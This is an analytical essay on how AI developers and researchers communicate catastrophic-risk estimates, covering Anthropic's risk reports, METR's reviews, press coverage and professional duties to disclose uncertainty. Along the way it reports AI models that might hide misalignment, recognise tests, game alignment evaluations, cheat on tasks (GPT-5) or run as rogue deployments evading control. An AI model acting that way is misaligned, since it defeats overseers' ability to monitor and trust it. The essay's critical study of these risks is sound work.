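Words such as "unlikely" are too imprecise for some of the reasoning. Anthropic rests Claim 3 on four lines of evidence, two of which make unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely", yet it concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But the company's experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones could both fail if a model were good enough at hiding its misalignment.

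This is why Claim 1 matters so much. A covert capability is the ability to plan or act against the company's oversight without leaving signs that the company would pick up. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. An example with invented numbers shows how much that could matter. Suppose a harmful action has to get past three independent checks, and each misses it 10% of the time. The chance that it gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the model has strong covert capabilities, each check misses it 50% of the time, and the chance rises to 12.5%. A company that puts the probability of covert capabilities at 1% gets

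0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 12.5% ≈ 0.2%

If some embarrassing incident then leads it to put that probability at 10%, the total is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 12.5% ≈ 1.3%

The total is six times as high, although the checks are as good as before. Anthropic was therefore right to raise its rating because it had greater doubt about its argument, and could have explained the change to the public in much this way.

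thezvi doubts that Anthropic has much evidence for Claim 1. It comes largely from tests in which models did badly at reasoning without writing it down and at concealing their actions, and a model with strong covert abilities might recognise a test. The commentary also points out that Anthropic had failed to notice about 141,000 test runs with unintended internet access until it went back to look. Even so, thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now.

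Thezvi also makes a logical objection: if the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", as Claim 8 says, then a total that includes this risk can't be "very low". If so, Anthropic's arguments never supported the "very low" rating, though the company thought they probably still did. Anthropic could reply that "low" means something different in a single claim than in the overall verdict. That would answer the objection, but readers would then need two definitions of "low".

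The report's section on its limitations begins on page 67 of 186. Anthropic lists four ways it could be wrong: models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, they might recognise tests more often than it believes, and some context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. A competent outsider could investigate each of these weaknesses, which makes the list far more useful than a general statement that the future is uncertain. A few pages later, the report includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, one of the systems under assessment. thezvi reports that the review includes the concern that training may have shaped models to do well on the alignment tests.

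### METR's reviews

The most thorough public criticism of an Anthropic rating concerns a different danger, that AI could take over research and development in some field and so cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's February report rated this risk "very low" as well. METR published a review of that section in May, and its main finding was "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

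Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to surveys like this.

Each of these would weaken a survey by itself. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and all of them answer no. Even if they are a random sample, the result is compatible with about 14% of the whole staff believing that it could. Or suppose the form asks for a probability, and its lowest option is "under 50%". Somebody who thinks the chance is 45% ticks the same box as somebody who thinks it is 0.1%, though only the first answer should alarm the company. METR recommended surveying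 more people and offering finer options, which would solve these two problems. Neither change would help if the staff were wrong about what the model could do.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a small mistake that treated missing information as reassuring. More seriously, the argument considered the full automation of research but not the possibility that AI could speed research up dangerously before automating all of it.

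METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. In the months after Opus 4.6 came out, METR's own tests had indicated that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one of them. Together, these two points persuaded METR, although the lack of reports is weaker evidence than the tests, since a company that had automated its research might keep quiet about it.

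The February rating therefore turned out to be reasonable, but the argument for it was inadequate when published. A summary with room for only one of METR's findings could fairly report either that outside experts agree the risk is very low or that they find Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The first is more useful for deciding whether to worry about Opus 4.6, and the second for deciding how far to trust the next rating, when there may not be months of experience to make up for a weak argument.

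By August the basis for judging automated research had weakened in another way, which Anthropic disclosed. The company had found that its models were not yet doubling the pace of AI progress, the point at which it thinks self-improving AI may start to become a problem. However, Axios quotes it as "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports", because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date to which the assessment applied. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed, undetected, the company's threshold for early warning of higher risk.

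Readers also need to know what a reviewer was free to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They call the review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. For the November review, METR had much more access, and Anthropic could redact only non-public information. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

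A company's veto, even if never used, makes a favourable review less valuable because readers can't know whether an unfavourable one would have been published. METR's criticisms in May are some reassurance. Jurkovic and colleagues also provide some by stating the terms at the top of their review, before the findings.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, to request an outside review and approve the reviewer. thezvi notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and thinks it should next time.

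### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and outside assessors

OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their safety policies on capability thresholds. They ask whether a model could do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, and what safeguards it would then need. This avoids estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but the companies still have to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that judgement can be unreliable too.

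Axios reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Such a statement is useful because it shows the public that the company doesn't know and is treating its ignorance as a reason for caution. Anthropic made a similar admission in February about automated research, and responded by writing a report that its rules did not yet require. Neither statement includes an estimate of how likely the capability is, but "we can't rule it out" may be more helpful than "low" when deciding whether to delay a release.

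OpenAI has also given outsiders information about how far to trust its test results. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it sent the company an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether anything might have made the results misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in the results. An AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning also suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, although it found many cases of cheating. The public has to rely on METR's judgment of the answers, which is probably the best arrangement when the details are secret, provided that METR is free to report unsatisfactory answers.

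The closest thing to a common standard is a pilot exercise involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from AI agents that these companies use internally, including the risk of "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developers' permission or control. METR wrote the assessment itself and stated that, apart from what it noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. If each company had rated itself, readers could not have known whether one company's "low" was another's "moderate". A single assessor uses such terms consistently across companies, but any flaw in its method will affect all four assessments.

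### Governments

The British government's National Risk Register gives likelihood bands for many dangers, but not for AI, which the government assesses separately as a chronic risk. A band mainly saves the government from choosing an exact figure, and its width doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. A 10% flood risk based on a century of river records and a guess of 10% would both go into the 5–25% band.

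AI catastrophe would be hard to put in a band. Even ignoring the long time span, the middle half of the AI experts' extinction estimates in the 2022 tournament would overlap every band except the lowest and the highest. Any single band would hide this disagreement, but without a band, a citizen who looks up AI in the register learns neither what officials believe nor how divided their advisers are. The AI Security Institute's letter to the prime minister, which included the phrase "highly uncertain" and remarks on the limits of safety techniques, was more informative, but it reached the public only because Burnham used it before a committee.

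The UK government commissions the International AI Safety Report from a large group of international experts. The first full edition, in January 2025, set out the range of expert opinion on losing control of AI, from implausible to likely, without averaging it. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the latest edition, classes AI-enabled fraud as "established" and AI-driven manipulation as "emerging". These labels describe the state of the evidence and do not give a probability. Even for fraud, where individual cases are well documented, the summary notes that systematic data on frequency and severity remain limited. Policy recommendations are outside the report's scope, so ministers get a good account of what is unknown but no advice on how to respond.

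### What reaches the public

Anthropic's prospectus for its planned stock-market flotation describes the dangers to investors more bluntly than a one-word rating does. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports the company's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that it is hard to assess whether models are safe because they behave unexpectedly and may detect that they are being monitored. SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) also reports a warning that models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

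The warning that AI "could" be catastrophic is close to a disclaimer. It would be true at almost any level of risk, and it protects the company if something goes wrong. The point about monitoring is better, because it gives a reason why a reassuring test result might be wrong. It overlaps with the limitation about models that recognise tests, on page 68 of the August report. Within a few weeks, the company told one audience that the risk was low and another that it might be existential. The statements are compatible, since a low risk can be a risk of something terrible, but people would form very different pictures of the risk depending on which one they saw.

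When journalists summarized the August report for the public, they conveyed the reason for the new rating least well. Axios put "AI risks rising" in its headline and attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents. Most readers would take the headline to mean that the models had become more dangerous, though it is defensible, because greater doubt about a reassuring argument does raise the risk that a careful person should assume. Axios did better later in the article, where it observed that Anthropic seemed to find its own models hard to understand and quoted the passage about lower confidence in the research assessment.

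SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) made a worse mistake. It placed the new "low" rating under "smaller hazards", such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems, rather than under catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons. The rating concerns catastrophic harm from misaligned models, and Anthropic thinks tampering is one way such harm could come about. Three days later SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) repeated the description, crediting SiliconANGLE. It also repeated SiliconANGLE's error that the incidents were disclosed in June instead of July, which suggests that nobody had checked the original.

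A different kind of error appeared on the website of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) includes an AI-generated summary which states that Anthropic would not release its internal Model 2 because of concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. Anthropic had given Axios a different reason, that it trains many exploratory models it never intends to release. Safety may have played a part, and thezvi considers it one of several plausible explanations, but the summary presents a guess as something Anthropic disclosed. The page carries a notice that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views, but the notice does not identify which claims are doubtful.

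The Next Web came closest to explaining the change of rating, with its quotation about "very low" and its point about uncertainty. But its headline was about contractors' chats and bioweapon filters, and the article called the rating a "number".

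## The argument for a professional duty to disclose

Anthropic published its reasons for doubting the August rating, but anyone who relied on news reports would have had trouble finding them. Whether the company and its researchers owed the public more than publication depends on an argument with five premises:

1. The people who make AI risk estimates know, or could easily find out, that the basis of the estimates is weak.
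2. Other people rely on the estimates when they make decisions.
3. A number or rating from an expert implies that there is a sound method behind it, unless the expert says otherwise.
4. Professionals owe the people who rely on them whatever is material to those people's decisions.
5. Disclosing the weakness does no more harm than keeping quiet about it.

If all five premises are true, people who publish AI risk estimates have a professional duty to disclose how unreliable the estimates are. The forecasting record and developers' admissions support premise 1, while premise 5 depends on how audiences react when experts admit doubt. Premises 2, 3 and 4 can be tested on a dispute that began in September 2026, when a researcher gave a single number to a very large audience.

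### Who relied on "more than 10%"

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger gave the estimate of more than 10% within the next decade in a reply agreeing with Coxon. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Solving it means getting AI that is far more capable than people to do what its developers intend. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within days. Researchers at OpenAI supported the warning, and a senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop".

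The warning also reached people with decisions to make. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was convening senators for a briefing on AI's dangers. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that the warning might complicate Anthropic's flotation. Anthropic nevertheless completed the largest flotation on record in November, according to the Associated Press, so the warning can't have put off many investors.

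Gowers gives a clear example of relying on a risk estimate rather than just paying attention to it. He agreed to advise Jacob Tsimerman's new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He had put off reading about the subject because he feared what it might oblige him to do. He asks whether, if he came to believe that there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. The size of the probability determines what he thinks he must do. But he then studied the arguments himself, which most people have neither the time nor the training to do.

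Axios' editors called the researchers' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but still thought members of Congress needed to know about them. It is reasonable to rely on a warning from well-placed people in this way, and this is the kind of reliance that premise 2 describes.

Someone who acts on an expert's fear needs to know what the fear is based on, so disclosure matters even if people relied on the researchers' fear and not on the number. The reaction would probably have been much the same if Hubinger had posted 5% or 20%, but that only shows that the exact figure mattered less than its source.

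Reliance on a reassuring estimate is harder to see than reliance on an alarming one because it mostly consists of doing nothing. A regulator who reads "low" and turns to other business has relied on the rating. GDN Online reports that Hubinger had also described the risk from current models as "low". People who felt calmer after reading that relied on him as much as those who were alarmed by the 10% estimate.

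### What an expert's number implies

Critics of the post mostly objected that the number looked better supported than it was. Gold argues that stating a probability implies expertise and evidence. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could study infected populations, compare earlier outbreaks and draw on well-tested biology, whereas nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Wright (2026) complains in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* of "subjective hunches in seemingly objective statistics", and notes that Hubinger had earlier put the chance of existential risk from AI at about 80%. The two figures are compatible, since 80% is more than 10% and the earlier one, as Wright reports it, had no ten-year deadline. But a reader who saw only "more than 10%" could not tell whether Hubinger meant 11% or something far higher.

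Shendruk (2026) similarly complains in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that "10%" sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim. The article also shows how easily the details of an estimate get lost, because it quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but then gives the deadline as 2030, about six years too early.

Harford asks what a sensible estimate would look like and describes one attempt, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which involves Philip Tetlock. The project has AI forecasters predict disasters of increasing size, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. Smaller disasters are common enough that predictions about them can be checked, and they might reveal something about the larger ones. The forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by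 2050. An outsider can describe how the project reached these figures, which nobody can do for the estimate of "more than 10%".

The best case for premise 3 comes from a short post on the forum LessWrong, *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026). Valentine observes that most of the probabilities people read, such as rain forecasts, the odds of surviving surgery and polls, come from some well-understood procedure, so people naturally assume the same of an AI researcher's figure. Suppose your financial adviser told you that your portfolio had a 0.05% chance of going bust, and later admitted to having guessed. You would be angry even if 0.05% was the adviser's sincere opinion, because you would have made different choices if you had known it was a guess.

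The analogy is good but not perfect. The client can complain that the adviser skipped a calculation that was possible and didn't say so. An AI researcher has no accepted calculation to do, so only the complaint about not saying so applies. The adviser also has a paying client, unlike the researcher. And the adviser's guess led the client to take too much risk, while Hubinger's could lead people to take too little, or to give up a career or spend years in fear. The analogy fits a company that rates its own product's risk "low" better than it fits Hubinger.

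Many people who use probabilities for one-off events reject the premise. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. The right probability of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a number can ask the person who gave it.

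Alexander is right about what a probability means, but listeners also draw conclusions from the setting in which it is stated. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation works because people assume that speakers have adequate evidence for what they say. If a surgeon says that an operation has a 2% risk of death, the patient will assume that somebody has counted deaths. Grice called such an unstated message an implicature, and noted that a speaker can cancel it without contradiction, as in "The risk is 2%, but that's my guess, because nobody has done this operation before". This is why premise 3 includes the words "unless the expert says otherwise".

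Alexander's readers can leave a comment asking how reliable an estimate is, but that doesn't work for a post that millions of people have seen, most of them in somebody else's summary. Alexander himself says that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about landing on Mars, which are more lightly held than a weather forecast. If Hubinger had added a phrase like that, he would have answered much of the criticism.

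The anonymous post *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives a different reason for stating a number: it leads people to ask why a scientist would believe such a thing, and the conversation can then turn to the reasons. On this view, calibration isn't interesting. This may work among friends, but a headline usually gives the number without the reasons, and GDN Online points out that Hubinger did not explain how he thought AI could wipe people out.

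Neither Gold nor Valentine cites a survey of what the public takes "10%" to mean, so premise 3 is plausible but not established. According to Axios, people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but people outside heard a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had told passengers that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Other listeners thought it was marketing. The premise requires only that many people will assume there is a method, and that the speaker can foresee this.

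Gold concludes that researchers should warn people without using numbers. Valentine considers this too, along with quoting a survey or declining to give an estimate, and observes that all three leave out what the researcher thinks. Wright quotes Sam Altman as saying he has "never known how to put an exact number on p(doom)". This is honest, but a listener learns little except that the number isn't zero. The remaining option is for researchers to say that there are no good models, that researchers disagree about background assumptions, and that if forced to give a number they would say 20%. Valentine likes this option, but warns that the caveats usually get lost when the answer is quoted.

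### What other professions require

Premise 4 is about whether an estimator owes a correction to people who rely on an estimate and assume that it has a sound basis. Several professions have written rules about this.

The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States requires members to include all relevant information in professional reports, statements and testimony, and forbids statements that omit a material fact. Members must also put public safety first. If somebody overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

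The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, is more directly relevant. Computing professionals should, under the code, disclose a system's limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties" and give employers, users and the public objective evaluations. The 2018 edition specifically mentions machine learning. It states that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them frequently as people use it, or not deploy it. An unreliable risk estimate is therefore a reason under the code to act differently, as well as something to disclose.

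Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, have the most specific rules. In Britain, Technical Actuarial Standard 100 requires them to explain the significant limitations of their models and the nature and extent of any material uncertainty in their results. American actuaries have a similar standard on modelling. The American Statistical Association's guidelines say practitioners should look for known or suspected defects in their data and methods and explain how these could affect the conclusions others draw.

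All of these rules support disclosure, but they differ on who should receive it. An actuary's duty is mainly to the "intended users" of a report. If a pensioner finds the report online and misreads it, the actuary has probably done nothing wrong. An AI company could make the same argument about a risk report written for specialists. But Anthropic publishes its ratings on its website and discusses them with journalists, so the public is one of the audiences it has chosen. Hubinger also chose a public audience by posting on X.

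Medicine has the most developed test of what counts as material. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in Lanarkshire, Scotland, in 1999. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't mention this risk because severe injury to the baby was very unlikely and most diabetic women, if told, would ask for a caesarean. Her son's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

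In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court replaced the rule that a doctor only had to disclose what a responsible body of doctors would have disclosed. Disclosure now depends on whether a risk is material, meaning that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or that the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The judges added that materiality can't be reduced to a percentage, since it also depends on how bad the outcome would be and what the alternatives are.

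The doctor said nothing because the information would have changed what her patients chose, and that is why it was material. An AI company might likewise worry that people would demand a slower release if it admitted how weak the basis for a "low" rating is, but that would be a reason to tell them. The change of rule also matters because, if AI companies had to meet only the standard that responsible AI companies set for themselves, they could all agree to disclose very little.

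*Montgomery* was about disclosing a risk, not about disclosing how weak an estimate of a risk is. But a patient would think it significant that nobody had measured the danger of an operation, and the General Medical Council's guidance on consent tells doctors to discuss uncertainties as well as risks. The court also said that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by bombarding the patient with technical information she can't be expected to grasp. By that standard, the list of limitations deep inside Anthropic's August report is not enough for the public, however useful it is to specialists.

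The comparison with doctors is weaker on who is owed the information. A doctor has one patient, who can refuse the treatment, but nobody asks the public for consent before a company releases a model. That doesn't remove the company's duty to inform them, because people who can't refuse a risk still make decisions about it, for example when they vote, choose a job or decide whether to support a law. They also have less protection than a patient, and this doesn't justify telling them less.

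### Expert evidence with no error rate

American courts have faced a similar problem with forensic evidence. For decades, examiners testified that a bullet, bite mark, hair or shoeprint matched a defendant, though often no one had measured how frequently such testimony was wrong. Some claimed an error rate of zero. In 2009 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that prosecutors were introducing much of this evidence without meaningful validation or measurement of error rates, as the Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics* recounts.

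In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) examined six forensic methods, which compare DNA, bite marks, fingerprints, firearm marks, footwear and hair. The White House (2016) announced that the council had reviewed more than 2,000 papers and consulted examiners, judges and lawyers on both sides. The council asked whether each method had "foundational validity". The definition, quoted in Temple Law School's *POTUS, PCAST and Forensics*, requires that several groups have tested the method under realistic conditions, shown that it gives repeatable results and estimated how often its conclusions are wrong. The council wrote that without such estimates, an examiner's statement that two samples are similar is "scientifically meaningless".

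Only one firearms study met the council's standard. It was a black-box study, meaning that researchers counted examiners' mistakes on samples of known origin, without regard to how the examiners reached their answers. In 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns, examiners wrongly declared a match 22 times and answered "inconclusive" 735 times. Excluding the inconclusive answers, the error rate was 22 in 1,443, or about 1 in 66. NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, notes that the council put the upper 95% confidence limit at 1 in 46, and that the examiner should report both figures if a court allowed the evidence.

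An error rate like this can change what a match means. Suppose that 1,000 guns in a city could have fired the shot, the police test one of them at random, and the examiner declares a match. If the examiner tested every gun, about 15 (999/66) of those that didn't fire the shot would match, along with the one that did. The chance that the tested gun fired the shot is therefore about 1 in 16, or 6%. If other evidence had already put the chance at 50%, the match would raise it to 98.5%. A juror who assumes that examiners never make mistakes would put it at 100% in both cases. The council thought that jurors tend to believe examiners almost never make mistakes.

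Other methods did worse. The council found no meaningful evidence that examiners could identify a particular shoe from its print, and advised against spending much money on validating bite-mark analysis. It also cited an FBI study in which DNA tests showed that 11% of the hairs examiners had matched under a microscope came from different people. The examiners were not necessarily lying. John Butler, a forensic scientist at the US standards agency NIST, asks "Do you have data to support your claims?" in Physics Today's *Courtroom forensic evidence often lacks scientific validity, report finds* (2016).

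An honest forensic examiner whose error rate has never been measured is in much the same position as an AI researcher with no record of predicted catastrophes. Both have training and experience, and both may be right. But a juror or voter who hears a confident statement can't tell that nobody has measured its accuracy. The forensic case strongly supports premise 4 because disclosure takes so little effort. An examiner can say "Nobody has tested how often examiners like me are wrong" in five seconds, and saying it could keep an innocent person out of prison.

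The cases differ in what should happen next. PCAST (2017) explains in an addendum that its report was about when courts should admit such testimony. A judge can exclude a bite mark and let the jury decide on the other evidence, but a regulator that ignores every unvalidated estimate of a new model's danger still has to allow or forbid its release. Researchers can also measure forensic error by giving examiners more samples, but they can't run repeated trials of potential AI catastrophes to see how often the estimates are wrong.

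"Scientifically meaningless" is also too strong if it means that an untested expert's opinion carries no information. Someone who has compared hairs for 20 years probably does better than chance, and someone who has studied AI systems for seven years probably knows more about their dangers than a randomly chosen person. But listeners may give the opinion much more weight than it deserves, and they can't correct for this if nobody tells them the expert is untested. Expert opinion about AI can't be excluded as evidence, so preventing this mistake depends more on disclosure.

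### Fischhoff's duty to inform

Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who has studied risk communication for decades, gives the most direct argument for a duty to disclose. In *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that an expert's knowledge has little practical value unless the people who receive it know how sound it is, and may do harm if it makes them too confident. Experts therefore "owe decisionmakers candid assessments of what they do and do not know". On this account, the duty follows from the purpose of expert advice, which is to help somebody decide, and doesn't depend on a licence or a contract.

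One of Fischhoff's examples shows what happens when experts leave the listener to guess what they mean. In 1951 American intelligence analysts judged that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the forecast, later asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to that wording, what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1, or 20% to 80%.

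In October 2005, Fischhoff and colleagues asked two groups of experts how likely the H5N1 bird flu virus was to begin spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most public health experts said about 10%. Experts in technology, whom Fischhoff calls as smart a lay audience as one could imagine, gave higher figures. They had probably seen that the health experts were very worried and assumed that the probability must be high. But a 10% chance was worrying enough, because the experts expected the virus to kill 15% of those infected. Even highly educated listeners could not work out the probability from how worried the experts were. This counts against Gold's proposal to warn people without numbers.

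When experts give a number, listeners also need to know how to interpret it. American weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain, but Tetlock found that foreign policy experts were generally overconfident. A listener who hears "70%" can't tell from the number alone whether the expert is well calibrated or overconfident.

Fischhoff considers why experts don't disclose their uncertainty, and most of the reasons he gives have come up in the AI debate. Some think their uncertainty is obvious, but people habitually overestimate how much others already know. Some expect the public not to understand, but laypeople can get the gist of a sentence like "We have little experience with the effects of current ocean acidification" without having studied chemistry. Others fear criticism, or don't know how to express doubt to a professional standard. Fischhoff thinks experts should test their messages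 by asking a few non-experts to paraphrase them, which Hubinger could have done in an afternoon.

Fischhoff also says decision-makers have a responsibility to demand that experts disclose uncertainty, and to protect those who do. In a separate article for SciDev.Net, Fischhoff writes that scientists can't fulfil the duty without a two-way conversation to learn what their audience needs. A minister can have that conversation with the AI Security Institute, but members of the public mostly have no one to have it with, so whoever addresses them has to anticipate their questions.

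### Does the duty reach AI researchers?

AI researchers don't need a licence to practise. Most American states don't license forensic examiners either, yet examiners are still expected to disclose error rates. The ACM's code is meant for all computing professionals, and the statisticians' guidelines apply to anyone who does statistical work. The Environmental Law Institute's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty* describes a survey which found that scientists have no unified code of ethics either, but that respondents named honesty, transparency and pointing out gaps in knowledge among their professional norms. The lack of a licence mainly affects enforcement. An actuary can lose the right to practise, whereas a researcher who ignores the ACM's code risks little more than losing ACM membership.

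Professions have different norms about uncertainty. *The Ethics of Communicating Scientific Uncertainty* (2015), the record of a panel discussion, contrasts those of scientists, lawyers and journalists. Lawyers told the Environmental Law Institute that they have to choose the data that best support their client, within limits set by their duty to the court. A risk report in which a company argues for its own rating is somewhere between science and advocacy. If it is advocacy, readers should know that, and somebody should argue the other side, as METR sometimes does.

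Firms arguably owe the public a fuller account than individuals do, because they hold the test results, publish the ratings and decide which models to release. But that may not exempt individuals. An employee may be unable to describe confidential tests, but no confidentiality agreement prevents a researcher from explaining how they arrived at their own estimate, which only they know. Firms also speak through individuals. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a highly critical post, reports that when Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether AI could kill all humans, the closest he came to an answer was that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high". Wright reports that Amodei has previously put that chance at 10–25%. The two statements are consistent only if a chance of up to 25% counts as "not all that high", and the firm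 is in the best position to clarify what he meant.

Hubinger owed his readers some disclosure, even though he wrote "I personally think" and could say that he was giving a personal opinion and not professional advice. He was writing about his own field and his own employer, in the same post as a claim about what "we" at the company believe, and people listened because of his job. Readers could tell from "personally" whose opinion it was, but not whether he had calculated it. He owed them less than the writers of a risk report owe their readers, just as a doctor who guesses at a stranger's illness over dinner owes less than one who has taken on a patient. It would be absurd to expect a technical appendix with every social media post. Perhaps he only needed to add "this is a judgement call and nobody has a good model".

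The objection that a weakness can't be reported if nobody can measure it is mistaken, because researchers can report that they have no measurement. They can't honestly attach a margin of error if they don't know how far off the estimate might be, and an invented one would repeat the original fault. The American intelligence agencies acknowledged such a limit in 2007, when they explained that "may be" and "suggest" in their reports mean that they can't assess the likelihood because information is missing or fragmentary. An AI company can likewise say which evidence is missing.

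### Not misleading people, and telling them unasked

Much of what critics wanted from Hubinger follows from a duty not to mislead, which applies to anyone who speaks in public. If an expert has no method behind a bare "10%" and can foresee that many listeners will assume there is one, the expert should correct that mistake. This argument requires premise 3 but not premise 4, so it doesn't matter whether AI research is a profession. The argument also applies to a rating of "low", which, at the end of a long technical document, implies a method at least as strongly as a bare number does.

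Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer, goes further. Willison (2026) summarises an essay in which Cantrill recalls causing unjustified panic among less technical people as a young man and warns other technologists against doing the same. Cantrill thinks the fear is unfounded, but that is a separate charge from misleading the public, since a researcher could avoid misleading people and still frighten them. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic researcher whom Wright quotes, insisted that the company's staff were simply scared, and they are entitled to say so.

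A duty to volunteer information is more demanding, because it applies even to someone who has said nothing misleading. Nadine Montgomery told her doctor that she was worried about her baby's size, but didn't ask about the specific risk. The Supreme Court held that she didn't need to, since a patient who doesn't know about a risk can't ask about it. Members of the public also can't ask about covert capabilities, or tests that models can recognise, if they have never heard of them.

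Suppose a company honestly rates its model's risk "very low" in April, then discovers in July that its monitoring has missed several incidents. If people still rely on the rating, leaving it uncorrected begins to mislead them, so even the weaker duty requires an update. Now suppose the company had never published a rating, but its staff had privately estimated the risk at 10%, with little confidence. Keeping quiet would not imply anything false, so only a duty to volunteer information would require the company to disclose the estimate.

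Coxon alleges something between the two, that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If that is true, and they leave the public with a much lower estimate than their own, they are misleading people by understatement. This would be at least as serious as Hubinger's bare percentage, though it attracts less criticism because nobody can quote it.

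The case for a duty to disclose without being asked is strongest for developers. They create the risk, hold evidence that outsiders can't obtain, and ask other people to accept it. An academic who privately guesses that the risk is 5% does none of these things and has no duty to announce the guess. Similarly, the engineers' code requires engineers to report dangers they find in their own work, but not to look for dangers elsewhere.

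## What the law already requires

Lawmakers have made parts of this duty legally binding, mostly since 2025. Some rules forbid misleading statements about risk, which a company can obey by saying nothing. Others require developers to publish a risk assessment, which they can do without admitting any doubt. Very few require developers to disclose the assessment's weaknesses.

### California's ban on misleading statements

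The most direct rule is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk.

The act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Courts will have to decide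 what "foreseeable" means, a question on which Japanese judges disagreed after Fukushima.

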